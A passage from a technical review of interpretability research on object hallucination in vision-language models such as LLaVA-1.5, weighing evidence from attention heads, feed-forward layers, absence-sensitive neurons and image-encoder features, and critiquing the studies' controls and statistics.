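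With a limit of 128 tokens, the gap looks much wider, with absent objects in 51.3% of the unmodified model's captions and 21.5% of the modified model's. But the unmodified model's captions were nearly twice as long. When cut off at 64 tokens, they averaged about 50 words, closer to the modified model's average of about 44, and 28.0% of them contained an absent object. So most of the 30-point gap disappears when the captions are of similar length.

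As a control, the experiment also applied the same training to 32 random heads, matched layer by layer. On a separate set of 200 images, this left the share at 40.0%, about the same as with no training, while training the selected heads lowered it to 10.0%. The selected heads clearly influence captions in a way the random heads do not. However, human captions in COCO are short, so the training also taught brevity, and the control compares only CHAIR scores. The selected heads may influence when the model stops writing as much as whether it names an absent object. The 10.0% is also hard to reconcile with the main test, where the same kind of add-on lowered the share only to 26.5%.

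### Do hallucinated objects get less attention?

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found no systematic difference in how much attention LLaVA-1.5 gives the image when it is about to name a real object and when it is about to name a hallucinated one. If the model hallucinated simply because it attended too weakly to the image, attention should be lower for hallucinated objects. They used 500 COCO images and compared attention in layers 20 to 27, where the weight on the image is highest when the model is about to name an object. The supplement extends the result to the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

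According to Sandhu and colleagues, however, the earlier paper *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that real objects received more visual attention than hallucinated ones. Averaging could also hide differences in a few heads. If ten of the 256 heads in layers 20 to 27 reduced their attention to the image from 0.4 to 0.2 for hallucinated words, the average would fall by less than 0.01. The finding of equal attention is therefore compatible with hallucination heads, but it is evidence against the idea that the model as a whole stops attending to the image when it hallucinates.

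The most heavily weighted patches differ in content between real and hallucinated objects. Wang, Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vectors at these image positions and got word pieces such as "suit" and "lug" before the model named a real suitcase, but "bottle" before it named a hallucinated handbag.

The researchers then masked those patches in the photograph and had the model rewrite the caption. The hallucinated object disappeared about twice as often as it persisted. They attribute the hallucinations that disappeared to an ambiguous patch, and those that persisted, such as a microwave that the model kept adding to a kitchen, to a language prior. The two-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to how common each cause is, because a rewritten caption can omit an object for other reasons. In one of their examples, masking removed a hallucinated bicycle from the caption of a scene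 with a couch on the grass, but the new caption also left out a parked car. Masks of the same size elsewhere in the image would show how often objects drop out by chance.

### Restoring modules instead of removing them

Other researchers damage the image and then see which module can repair the answer. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat about objects that were present in 500 COCO images. They recorded the probability of "yes" with the original image and again with noise added to it. In a third run, also with the noisy image, they put back the output that one module had produced from the original. The recovery rate is the share of the lost probability that returns:

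$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If noise lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.3 and restoring one module raises it to 0.6, the recovery rate is 0.5.

Attention at the last position had a strong effect in the middle layers. Early feed-forward layers had their effect at the image positions of the object, middle ones at the object's name in the question, and late ones at the last position. These results describe how the model recognises an object that is there, but they provide little evidence about false objects because the questions include none.

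The remedy built on these results worked about equally well with either kind of module. Li, Ye and colleagues added the outputs of the most influential middle layers to those of later layers, then rescaled the result to its original length. On POPE's adversarial questions, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 85.2% with both kinds of module, 84.9% with attention alone and 85.1% with feed-forward layers alone. As with NoLan, some of this gain may come from decoding rather than from the remedy. The caption results are more convincing. The share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 52.8% to 34.6%, while recall rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.2%.

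So passing more of the middle feed-forward layers' output forward seems to help, but Guo and colleagues improved answers slightly by weakening one such layer. These results may not conflict, because the rescaling reduces a later layer's own contribution to make room for what the method adds.

### The polarity flip

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* applies a similar method to false objects in five newer models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and InternVL3 in two sizes. The researchers used 1,000 adversarial POPE questions per model and compared cases where the model correctly said no to an absent object with cases where it said yes. They added enough noise to the image vectors to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored the original output of one attention or feed-forward layer. With Δ as the score of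 the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, a module's indirect effect is

$$IE(c) = \Delta_{\text{restored}}(c) - \Delta_{\text{noisy}}$$

They assigned a module to the "grounding pathway" if its effect was clearly larger when the model was right, and to the "hallucination pathway" if its effect was clearly larger when the model was wrong. Between 26 and 48 modules per model qualified. In LLaVA-1.6, 48 of the 64 modules did, so "pathway" here covers most of the network.

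The paper lists the three strongest grounding modules and the three strongest hallucination modules for every model. Feed-forward layers make up 13 of the 15 grounding modules and 8 of the 15 hallucination modules, so these lists don't support ranking attention first. LLaVA-1.6's strongest grounding modules are the feed-forward layers at layers 20, 18 and 17. Guo and colleagues had traced the language prior in LLaVA-1.5 to the feed-forward layers at the same depth.

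The study's new method, Conditional Pathway Analysis, restores a whole pathway at once and compares the result with the sum of its modules' separate effects. The researchers ran it on 400 questions per model. The average effect of a grounding module was positive when the model was right (+0.13 to +1.59, depending on the model) and negative when it was wrong (−0.07 to −1.08). They call this a polarity flip and conclude that the grounding modules still carry a strong signal during hallucination, but it supports the false answer.

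However, much of the flip follows from the experiment's design. Suppose noise leaves "yes" and "no" with equal scores, so that Δ is zero. Restoring a module that carries the model's original answer might then raise Δ to +0.5 if that answer was right, or lower it to −0.5 if it was wrong. Any module that passes on the model's answer will therefore show a flip, whether the mistake happened there or earlier. Guo and colleagues' band of layers behaved the same way, though one study calls this behavior grounding and the other calls it a language prior.

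The name "hallucination pathway" is also misleading. In four of the five models, restoring one of this pathway's modules on a hallucinated question moved the score, on average, slightly towards the correct "no". Restoring modules in the grounding pathway moved it towards the false "yes".

Conditional Pathway Analysis also found that restoring all the modules in a pathway together had about a third of the effect expected from summing the sizes of their separate effects. The researchers interpret this as redundancy, meaning that several modules carry copies of the same information, but effects that cancel each other out would produce the same result. If three modules have independent effects of +1, +1 and −1, restoring all of them gives +1, which is a third of the summed sizes, even though none duplicates another. Effects of mixed sign were common in both pathways.

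### What the 76% reduction costs

The researchers then suppressed the hallucination pathway while the model ran, multiplying the output of its modules by 0.25 or 0.5. In LLaVA-1.6, suppressing all 30 modules lowered accuracy by nine points, so they suppressed only the strongest ten. They report that false "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most two points.

Accuracy can stay level while the model misses more real objects. If half the questions concern objects that are present, as in POPE, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of absent objects the model rejects. That makes it possible to calculate recall from the published figures:

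| Model | False yes answers, before and after | Present objects recognised, before and after (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88.0% → 73.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92.4% → 78.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 91.5% → 84.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 84.8% → 78.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% |

In every model, recall fell by at least as many points as the rate of false yes answers did. The 76% is the result for Llama-3.2-Vision, which also began answering no for about one in seven of the objects that were present. The 40% for LLaVA-1.6 amounts to four fewer false answers out of 200. Although the paper describes a test set of 400 questions, the percentages for Llama, Qwen and the smaller InternVL3 correspond to whole numbers of answers only if there were 500. Those results may include the 100 questions that the researchers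 used to choose the strength of suppression.

When the researchers suppressed the same number of random modules, false yes answers did not fall in any of the three models where they tried it, so the choice of modules matters. They also argue that suppression does not merely make the model more inclined to say "no", because silencing the grounding pathway instead reduces accuracy to chance. But that shows only that the model needs the grounding modules. A more direct test would leave the model intact and raise the score required for a "yes" until false yes answers fall to 4.4%. If the model still recognised at least 73.6% of present objects, a stricter threshold would work at least as well as suppression.

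The same concern applies to the claim that the pathway transfers to errors about relations between objects but not to errors about their attributes, such as colour. With the settings unchanged, false answers about relations on AMBER fell by 36% to 47% in Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B, and hardly at all in the other two models. False answers about attributes fell by 23% in Llama-3.2-Vision and 17% in InternVL3-8B, so there was some transfer to attributes too, though less than to relations. The right answer to all these questions was "no", so a model that answers "no" more often will do better on them. The best evidence that the effect goes beyond this comes from Qwen3-VL, where false answers fell by 36% on relations and not at all on attributes.

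### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Task | Change to the module | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Questions about present and absent objects | None (the logit lens reads scores before and after it) | Direct effect on the answer |
| Yang and colleagues | Captions | Output set to zero | Total effect on hallucinated words |
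| Li, Ye and colleagues | Questions about present objects | Original output restored under noise | Recovery of "yes" |
| *Dual-Pathway Circuits* | Questions about absent objects | Original output restored under noise | Recovery of the right answer's lead |

The difference between direct and total effects probably explains most of the conflict. Suppose attention in layer 15 brings the information "laid table, knife already mentioned" to the last position, as a vector that doesn't itself point towards any word. In layer 18, a neuron whose keys match this vector activates and adds the direction of "fork". Guo and colleagues' method would attribute the whole effect to the feed-forward layer, because the score of "fork" rises only there. If one removes the attention layer instead, the neuron stays inactive and "fork" disappears, so the effect is attributed to attention too. Both measurements are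 correct, and they describe the same route.

On this reading, hallucination heads and the language prior are parts of one explanation, in which the heads retrieve the earlier words and feed-forward neurons use them to predict what comes next. This would also help explain why removing attention has the larger average effect, since one attention layer supplies input to the neurons of many later layers. No study has yet shown this process for a hallucinated object, so it remains a hypothesis.

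The task matters because heads that attend to text have much more of it to attend to in a caption. By the time LLaVA-1.5 writes "fork", it has produced several sentences about the table, whereas a POPE question is only one short sentence. Heads that copy from the model's own earlier words could therefore cause many errors in captions and very few in POPE.

The choice of replacement for a module's output also matters. Zero is an unusual output for a whole layer, so setting it to zero may disturb later layers in ways unrelated to forks. Yang and colleagues checked this for single heads by substituting the average output, and the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). That result may not hold for whole layers, because replacing a whole layer's output is a larger disturbance.

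Removing and restoring can also give opposite results for the same module. If two modules each carry enough information to produce the answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, but restoring either one under noise recovers it. If the model needs both modules, removing either one loses the answer, and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

Adding noise to the image also cannot detect a pure language prior, however strong. A module that responds only to the text produces the same output whether the image is clean or noisy, so restoring that output has no effect. The hallucination pathway therefore includes only modules whose output depends on the image in some way, which makes it poor evidence for or against the feed-forward account.

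### A comparison that would decide

A fair ranking would require testing attention and feed-forward modules in the same model, on the same objects, in both captions and yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-1.5 would be the natural choice, since Guo and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used it. Researchers would match each hallucinated object with a real one that the model named with similar confidence. They would then replace a module's output with its average over other images and measure how much more the model's confidence drops for the hallucinated word than for the real one. They would do this once with later layers free to respond and once with those layers' outputs held fixed. If attention has a large effect in the first case and almost none in the second, it acts through later layers. Letting only the later feed-forward layers respond would show how much of the effect passes through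 them.

Even that wouldn't show where the mistake arises, because a feed-forward layer may be responding correctly to bad information. Attention's output is a sum over positions, so researchers can separate the part that comes from the image from the part that comes from text. They could take a second photograph of a laid table without a fork, for which the model doesn't add a fork when given the same preceding text. Then they would rerun the model on the first photograph, replacing the image part of the middle layers' attention output with the image part from the second.

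If "fork" disappears, the feed-forward layers could produce the right word from better visual information, so the fault lies in the information attention passed to them or in the image encoder. If "fork" remains, the text is the more likely source, and the next test would be to replace the text part with its average. If "fork" still appears, that would point to the feed-forward layers themselves, and it would make sense only then to look for the cause in their neurons rather than in the heads that supply them.

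## Which neurons register that a named object is missing?

The experiments described so far searched for neurons that push the model towards a false object. Kim and colleagues instead searched for what they call visual absence-aware neurons, whose activation changes when a word in the text has no counterpart in the image. If a user asks LLaVA-1.5 whether there is a fork on the table and the photograph shows none, such a neuron would respond at the word "fork". In their main experiments, the false object comes from the user's question, not the model's own caption.

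### The same question about two photographs

To find such neurons, the researchers needed words that fit one image but not another. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, had built a dataset that pairs photographs with a subject, a verb and an object, such as girl, lie and grass, along with photographs that differ in one of the three. The differences were often hard to see, so Kim and colleagues assembled 600 new pairs with clearer differences. In one pair, a dog lies in a meadow in the first photograph and on a bed in the second. Each photograph goes with two yes-or-no questions, in this example one about the meadow and one about the bed. This gives 2,400 combinations of image and question, half of which have "no" as the right answer.

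Each question is paired with both photographs, so a neuron that responds only to the word "bed" would activate equally for both. Any difference in a neuron's activation between the two must come from the picture.

The researchers also wrote neutral questions that name neither option, such as "What is the dog lying on?" LLaVA-1.5 answered 88.6% of these correctly, but only 71.5% of the yes-or-no questions. It was right 95.2% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 48.0% of the time, slightly below chance, when it was "no". It therefore failed 52.0% of the "no" questions, compared with 11.4% of the neutral ones. If both sets cover the same photographs, the model accepted a wrong word in at least 40% of the "no" questions even though it could name the right one when asked neutrally.

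### Scoring a neuron

For every yes-or-no question that the model answered correctly, Kim and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation at the word that differs between the photographs. The image comes before the question in the model's input, so by this point attention may already have compared the word with the picture. Each neuron then has one set of activations for present words and another for absent words. The researchers sorted both sets into bins and measured how much they overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient. If $p_k$ is the share of present words in bin $k$ and $q_k$ the share of absent words, the neuron's score is

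$$S = 1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k\,q_k}$$

The score ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no bin in common. Suppose there are two bins, low and high, and a neuron's activation is low for 80% of present words and high for 20%, with the shares reversed for absent words. The overlap is √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8, so the score is 0.2. Guessing "absent" whenever this neuron's activation is high, and "present" otherwise, would be right 80% of the time, so a neuron with a low score can still be informative. If the shares were 90% and 10%, the score would be 0.4. Some neurons in LLaVA-1.5 scored above 0.4, and high scores were most common in the middle layers.

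The score ignores direction, so a neuron that responds less to absent words can score as high as one that responds more. Keeping only correct answers removes about half of the absent words but only 5% of the present ones, so the two sets no longer contain the same words equally often. A neuron that responds to particular words, whatever the picture, could get part of its score from this imbalance.

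### How a neuron can respond to something that isn't there

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of response in image classifiers. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. They show that a network can produce this response by combining a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept with a positive input from something else. In the fork example, the word "fork" could raise the neuron's activation and signs of a fork in the image could lower it, so the neuron would activate strongly only when the word appears without the object.

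But a neuron wired this way for forks wouldn't respond to a missing bed, and Kim and colleagues report that the same neurons respond to the names of many absent things, including "woman" and "boy". That would require a more general negative input, such as a signal from earlier layers that the current word matches the picture. Such a signal would fit the neurons' position in the middle layers, but no one has identified one.

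A comparison of activation patterns suggests that the neurons don't depend on particular words. The patterns for two different words were similar when both named objects were missing from the image, and also when both were present. The patterns for the same word were much less alike when its object was present in one case and missing in the other. This is partly because the researchers picked neurons whose activations separate present from missing objects. New words and photographs would give a better test.

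The pairs also don't quite meet Hesse and colleagues' definition, because they change the whole photograph and not only the object. BEAF, one of the benchmarks in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), would come closer because its creators digitally removed objects from photographs. If a neuron responds to an object's absence, its activation at the object's name should rise when the object is removed from an otherwise unchanged picture.

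### Zeroing and doubling 900 neurons

To test whether these neurons affect the answer, Kim and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 8 to 16. These 900 neurons are about 0.26% of the total. The researchers set their activations to zero or doubled them, but only at content words, leaving out punctuation and the question's fixed phrases. They did the same to 900 random neurons.

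| Change to LLaVA-1.5 | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 48.0% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 96.0% | 41.5% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 95.2% | 50.5% |
| Random neurons set to zero | 95.2% | 48.5% |
| Random neurons doubled | 95.2% | 47.7% |

Suppressing visual absence-aware neurons makes the error worse, whereas suppressing the hallucination heads reduced it. A search for neurons that are unusually active when a model hallucinates could easily pick out visual absence-aware neurons, since they are active at exactly the words that have no support in the image. Silencing them would then remove part of what helps the model say "no".

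The effects are small. The percentages fit 600 "no" questions, so zeroing the selected neurons lost a net 39 correct answers and doubling them gained a net 15. Whether the gain of 15 is more than chance depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, check this with McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed. The gain would be convincing if 20 wrong answers became right and 5 right ones became wrong, but chance could easily explain it if the numbers were 60 and 45. Kim and colleagues report only the net result. The loss of 39 is much less likely to be due to chance, because it would be significant unless about 400 of the 600 answers had changed.

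The comparison with random neurons also needs care. Cavus and colleagues retested the claims of *H-Neurons* in a text-only setting, using the open model Gemma 3 4B and 500 held-out questions at a time. Silencing nine selected neurons lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. Kim and colleagues don't say whether their random neurons came from the same layers as the selected ones.

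A general push towards "yes" would also produce a similar table. The model already answers "yes" to 95% of the questions where that is right, so almost all of the change would appear as errors on the "no" questions. Under a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, a push strong enough to lose 39 correct "no" answers would gain about nine correct "yes" answers. The actual gain was five, which is too close to nine to tell the two explanations apart.

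Swapping activations between the two photographs would better test whether the neurons carry information about absence or only push the answer in one direction. Researchers could show the model the photograph with the bed, ask whether the dog is lying on the bed, and replace the 900 neurons' activations at the word "bed" with those from the meadow photograph. If the neurons carry information about absence, this swap should make the model more likely to answer "no", and the reverse swap should make it more likely to answer "yes". A fixed push in one direction can't explain both effects.

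Even if the neurons carry this information, they carry only part of it. The unmodified model answers "no" to about 5% of the questions where the object is present. If it relied only on the 900 neurons to detect absence, zeroing them should have reduced its correct "no" answers to about that level, but 41.5% remained. The remaining correct answers may depend on neurons just below the cut-off. In the retest by Cavus and colleagues, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Zeroing the next 100 neurons in each layer would show whether the top 100 in LLaVA-1.5 are special. Without that result, the intervention doesn't support the claim that the information is localized in the selected neurons.

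### Did selection and testing use the same questions?

The questions Kim and colleagues used to score the neurons probably overlapped with the ones they ran the intervention on. Both came from their own set of questions, and they don't report a separate test portion for the intervention. A split is still possible, because the 600 "no" questions are half of the 1,200 that the pairs allow.

If there was no split, the overlap affects the two results differently. Zeroing can lower accuracy only on questions the model had answered correctly, and the scores were based on activations from those same questions. The loss of 39 answers therefore comes from the selection questions. Doubling can raise accuracy only on questions the model had answered wrongly, which the selection excluded, so the gain of 15 is a cleaner test but a weaker result. In both cases the same photographs and words appear elsewhere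 in the set, so only new pairs would remove the problem.

### A detector that replaces the answer

Doubling the neurons corrected few errors, so Kim and colleagues also tried reading their activations directly. Their detector takes the activations of all neurons whose score exceeds a threshold β and classifies each word as present or absent. They call it a linear classifier in the main text, but according to their appendix it is a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units. For each model they tested, they trained a separate detector on questions that the model had answered correctly, setting aside a tenth for validation, and chose the β between 0.3 and 0.8 that gave the highest validation accuracy.

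For a yes-or-no question, the method discards the model's answer and uses the detector instead. It answers "no" if the detector marks any word in the question as absent from the image, and "yes" otherwise. In one example, a woman is wearing denim overalls. When the question is about a denim overall, the detector marks no word as absent, so the answer is "yes". When the question is about a denim dress, it marks a word as absent, so the answer is "no".

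Under this rule, the detector's mistakes accumulate across words. If it wrongly marks 5% of present words as absent and a question has three content words, about 14% of questions whose correct answer is "yes" will get a "no". The method does lean towards "no" on most benchmarks.

The method also assumes that an absent word always makes "no" the right answer. Kim and colleagues tested some exceptions, such as asking whether the object in a photograph of an empty hanger is for hanging clothes. The answer is "yes", although the picture shows no clothes. With LLaVA-1.5, the method answered 90% of such questions correctly. Under the rule, this means the detector usually didn't mark words such as "clothes" as absent. The neurons may therefore respond more to a mismatch between the picture and the claim in the question than to the absence of an object.

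### Does the model register absences that it doesn't report?

Kim and colleagues found that the neurons were highly active at words for things absent from the image, even when the model wrongly answered "yes" and gave "no" a low probability. They conclude that the model detects the absence internally but does not use this information in its answer.

On the paper's own questions, the detector raised accuracy from 48.0% to 77.5% when the correct answer was "no". Without it, the model had wrongly answered "yes" to 52% of these questions. Even if the detector caught every absent word that the model had already rejected, the other 29.5 points must come from that 52%. The detector therefore caught at least about 57% of the model's false "yes" answers, while wrongly rejecting about 10% of the questions about present words. It was trained only on questions the model had answered correctly, so its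 training included none of these errors.

The detector is better evidence than the intervention that the information exists, but it doesn't show that the selected neurons are necessary for reading it. Large random sets of neurons did about as well as selected ones in *NeuroActiSep*, and Kim and colleagues don't compare their detector with one trained on random neurons.

If the information exists, a later part of the model must either fail to pass it on or outweigh it. Attention has to carry the signal from the word "bed" in the question to the last position, where the model writes its answer. Chan and colleagues offer a possible reason why this fails. They studied LLaVA-1.5's tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question. In the model's last eight layers, much of the attention goes to the system tokens, the fixed text before the image, which carry little information about the question. When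 the researchers moved this attention to the image and the question, the model said "yes" less often and answered more accurately on five of six benchmarks. Removing the attention without redirecting it had almost no effect.

Moving the attention to the question alone generally helped more than moving it to the image alone. This would be expected if the signal of absence sits at the question's words and late attention picks up too little of it. But attending more to the question could also help the model detect fine differences in wording, as Chan and colleagues suggest, without involving absence neurons. To distinguish these explanations, one could zero the 900 neurons after moving the attention and check whether the gain disappears.

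### Rolling back a caption word

When the model writes a caption, the detector checks the model's own words, since there is no question to check. After LLaVA-1.5 writes "fork" and processes it as input, the detector reads the neurons' activations at that position. If it marks "fork" as absent, the method returns to the previous step, sets the score of "fork" to minus infinity and takes the next most probable token.

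The replacement may also name an object missing from the photograph, such as "spoon" after "a knife and a". So whenever the method has to go back twice within five tokens, it goes back one step further than before. Eventually it can remove the "and" and end the sentence after "knife".

Kim and colleagues also noticed that the neurons' response weakens as the caption gets longer. This is a serious problem because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. In captions by the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, a randomly chosen hallucinated object came later than a randomly chosen real one about 83% of the time. Position alone was therefore almost as good a detector as the best of the seven methods they tested, which scored 84%.

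Some of those methods themselves depend on position. When Chen and colleagues removed the sentences before an object, the scores of two attention-based methods fell, and over 90% of the drop came from the change in position rather than the lost content. They didn't test visual absence-aware neurons. The response of these neurons fades as the text gets longer, so a detector based on them would miss more of the late errors. To counter this, Kim and colleagues hide all earlier sentences except the most recent one when they read the activations.

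For LLaVA-1.5, the rollback lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object only from 60.0% to 58.6%. One possible reason is that the detector learned from words a questioner had chosen, whereas the model chooses the words in a caption, sometimes because its representation of the image already supports them. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a photograph of a skateboarder for which LLaVA mentioned a bench that wasn't there. A simple classifier trained to read objects from the model's internal vectors gave "bench" a high probability at several image positions. If the image vectors already indicate a bench, a neuron that compares the word with them would find a match, and the detector would not flag the bench as missing.

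## Can a false object start in the image encoder?

If the image vectors already indicate a bench, the language model may only be describing what it received. An image encoder can introduce a false object by itself. CLIP's encoder is also a transformer, and attention passes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of tablecloth carries some information about the cake next to it. People who caption a laid table often mention forks, so training on captions could teach the encoder to represent a fork wherever it detects a laid table. Lyu and colleagues think the encoder's fork feature was active for their photograph of a dining table because utensils so often appear in dining scenes.

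### Taking an image vector apart

For each patch, LLaVA-1.5's encoder produces a vector $v$ of 1,024 coordinates, and the sparse autoencoder has 64 times as many features. Each feature $i$ has a detector $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a direction $d_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$). Its activation $z_i$ is $\max(0,\; e_i \cdot v - b_i)$ if that is among the $K$ largest values, and zero otherwise. The rebuilt vector is then a sum over the few active features, with $b_i$ and $c$ as fixed offsets:

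$$\hat v = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Suppose $K$ were 2 instead of 20, and for a patch showing icing on a plate the detectors gave 9 for cake, 6 for plate, 2 for fork and −1 for dog. The network would keep only cake and plate and lose the weak fork signal, so $\hat v$ would be $c + 9d_{\text{cake}} + 6d_{\text{plate}}$.

The network is trained only to bring $\hat v$ close to $v$, without labels for what the features should mean. Because it can use only a few directions for each vector, it does best when each direction stands for something that often occurs as a unit, such as a dog's fur or a wheel. Lyu and colleagues used a variant called a Matryoshka autoencoder, which must also rebuild the vector using only the first 4,096, 12,288 or 28,672 features. This pushes general content into the early features and leaves detail to the later ones. The features they name fit this pattern, with dogs at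 number 2,480 and dogs in Christmas hats at number 61,697.

The researchers labeled each feature by looking at the 16 images that activate it most strongly, so a "fork feature" is one for which those images show forks. It may also respond weakly to knives or to the edge of a napkin, and these weak responses matter most when the photograph contains no fork.

### Always-on features and the noise test

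Ten of the roughly 65,000 features were among the 20 most active in every image. These ten respond to general textures and areas of colour and seem to carry no information specific to a scene. The other ten features in each image's top 20 are what Lyu and colleagues call image-specific features, such as those for cats or grass.

They then added increasing amounts of noise to the images and measured how many of the most active features changed:

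$$\Delta_K = 1 - \frac{\text{features in the top } K \text{ both before and after}}{K}$$

If 14 of the top 20 features stay in place, the score is 0.3. With more noise, more features changed and LLaVA-1.5 gave more wrong answers on POPE. The always-on features stayed largely stable, while the image-specific ones changed a great deal. Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that disrupted image-specific features cause hallucination. But noise damages the whole image, so it would change the features and make the answers worse even if neither affected the other.

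In one example, a photograph shows a Konica Minolta camera, which the model at first named correctly. At noise step 400 the model called it a Nikon, although the camera feature had lost only 6% of the activation it had at step 100. By step 900 the feature had lost most of its activation, and the model no longer mentioned a camera but described a colourful object, possibly a piece of art. The feature's activation tracks fairly well whether the model reports a camera at all, but it did little to predict the first false detail.

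### The dog behind the sheep

Changing single features gives more direct evidence. In one photograph, two people walk with a partly hidden sheep. LLaVA-1.5 described the sheep correctly but answered yes when the researchers asked whether there was a dog in the image. The dog feature was active alongside the sheep features. When the researchers set the dog feature to −10, the model answered no.

An autoencoder feature can't normally be negative, so a value of −10 both removes the signal for a dog and pushes the image vectors away from the dog direction, which might produce a "no" even if a dog were present. In another photograph, Lyu and colleagues made the model leave out real chairs by setting a chair feature to −30, and a real dog by setting a dog feature to −100. Setting three dog features to −10 each also removed a dog from the description of a complex scene.

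Strengthening features is a better test of whether an encoder error can reach the output. When the researchers set a dog feature's activation to 50, the model reported a dog in a picture of birds. In a more crowded scene, this took an activation of 500, or three dog features at 20 each. These results show that the language model will report an object that exists only in the encoder's output. But most of the 40 strongest features in an ordinary image have activations between 5 and 15, so the results don't show how often this happens without intervention.

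The black-apple case is harder to interpret. LLaVA-1.5 was shown a bowl of fruit containing a black apple and answered that the apple was red. A feature for red strawberries was unusually active, and suppressing it, or strengthening two apple features, changed the answer to "black". This suggests that the strawberry feature contributed to the error. But a language model would also be likely to answer "red" without an image, so the encoder may have provided only weak evidence for red, which the language prior then reinforced. Asking the same question without the image, and repeating the test with a fruit that is seldom red, would help to separate the encoder's effect from that of the language prior.

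### Are image-specific features the "primary drivers"?

Lyu and colleagues set whole groups of features to zero and asked LLaVA-1.5 the POPE questions from the random setting. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the image-specific features and hardly changed when they removed other groups. They base on this test their general claim that image-specific features are "the primary drivers of hallucinations".

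Accuracy and F1 together reveal which answers changed. Let $r$ be the share of present objects that get a "yes" and $f$ the share of absent objects that get one. Because half of POPE's questions concern present objects,

$$A = \frac{r + 1 - f}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

Solving for $r$ and $f$ gives

$$r = \frac{F_1(1-A)}{1-F_1}, \qquad f = r + 1 - 2A$$

With the image-specific features set to zero, accuracy was 0.6308 and F1 was 0.5736, so $r$ is 0.5736 × 0.3692 / 0.4264, or about 0.497, and $f$ is about 0.235. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation on the published scores.

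| Features set to zero | Accuracy | F1 | Present objects that get a "yes" (calculated) | Absent objects that get a "yes" (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.63% | 84.99% | 87.0% | 17.8% |
| Always-on | 84.68% | 85.08% | 87.4% | 18.0% |
| Random | 84.31% | 84.65% | 86.5% | 17.9% |
| Image-specific | 63.08% | 57.36% | 49.7% | 23.5% |

Correct "yes" answers fall from about 87% to 50%, while false "yes" answers rise only from about 18% to 24%. On 3,000 questions, this means about 560 more missed objects and 86 more hallucinated ones, so missed objects make up about 87% of the additional errors. The model therefore needs these features to recognise objects, as one would expect of features that represent the contents of the image.

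Guessing could explain even the additional false "yes" answers, without any misleading feature. The figures would be the same if the model answered as before on 38% of the questions and guessed on the other 62%, saying "yes" to 27% of those. The direction of the change also doesn't fit the claim very well. If active but misleading features, like the dog feature in the sheep picture, caused most false "yes" answers, then zeroing the active features should have removed many of those answers, but there were more of them afterwards. A misleading feature might be too weak to be among those removed, or guessing might hide the benefit of removing it, but in either case we can't tell from this test how much such features contribute.

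The random features were also a weak control, because Lyu and colleagues drew them from outside the top 20, where most features are inactive on any one image. The always-on features are a better comparison in that they are very active, but removing them takes away roughly the same thing from every image and leaves the differences between images intact.

To test whether the dog feature causes false reports of dogs, researchers could pair the sheep photograph, where the model wrongly reports a dog, with a similar one where it correctly reports none. They would lower the feature in the sheep photograph only to its level in the second one, and lower it by the same amount in photographs of real dogs. If false reports of dogs disappeared much more often than correct ones, that would be convincing evidence that the feature's excess activation causes the false reports.

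### Contrastive Neuron Steering

The method that Lyu and colleagues built on this analysis doesn't look for false objects at all. It strengthens whatever noise weakens:

1. Encode the clean image and a noisy copy, and compute the features of both, $z(v)$ and $z(v')$.
2. Take the difference, $\Delta z = z(v) - z(v')$.
3. Set $\Delta z_i$ to zero for the ten always-on features.
4. Add the rest back with strength λ, which gives $\tilde z = z(v) + \lambda\,\Delta z$.
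5. Decode $\tilde z$ and pass the result to the connector in place of the original vectors.

The researchers call step 3 "always-on neuron suppression", but it only excludes those features from the change. The best settings were λ = 1 and a noise step of about 500. The method needs one extra pass through the encoder and none through the language model.

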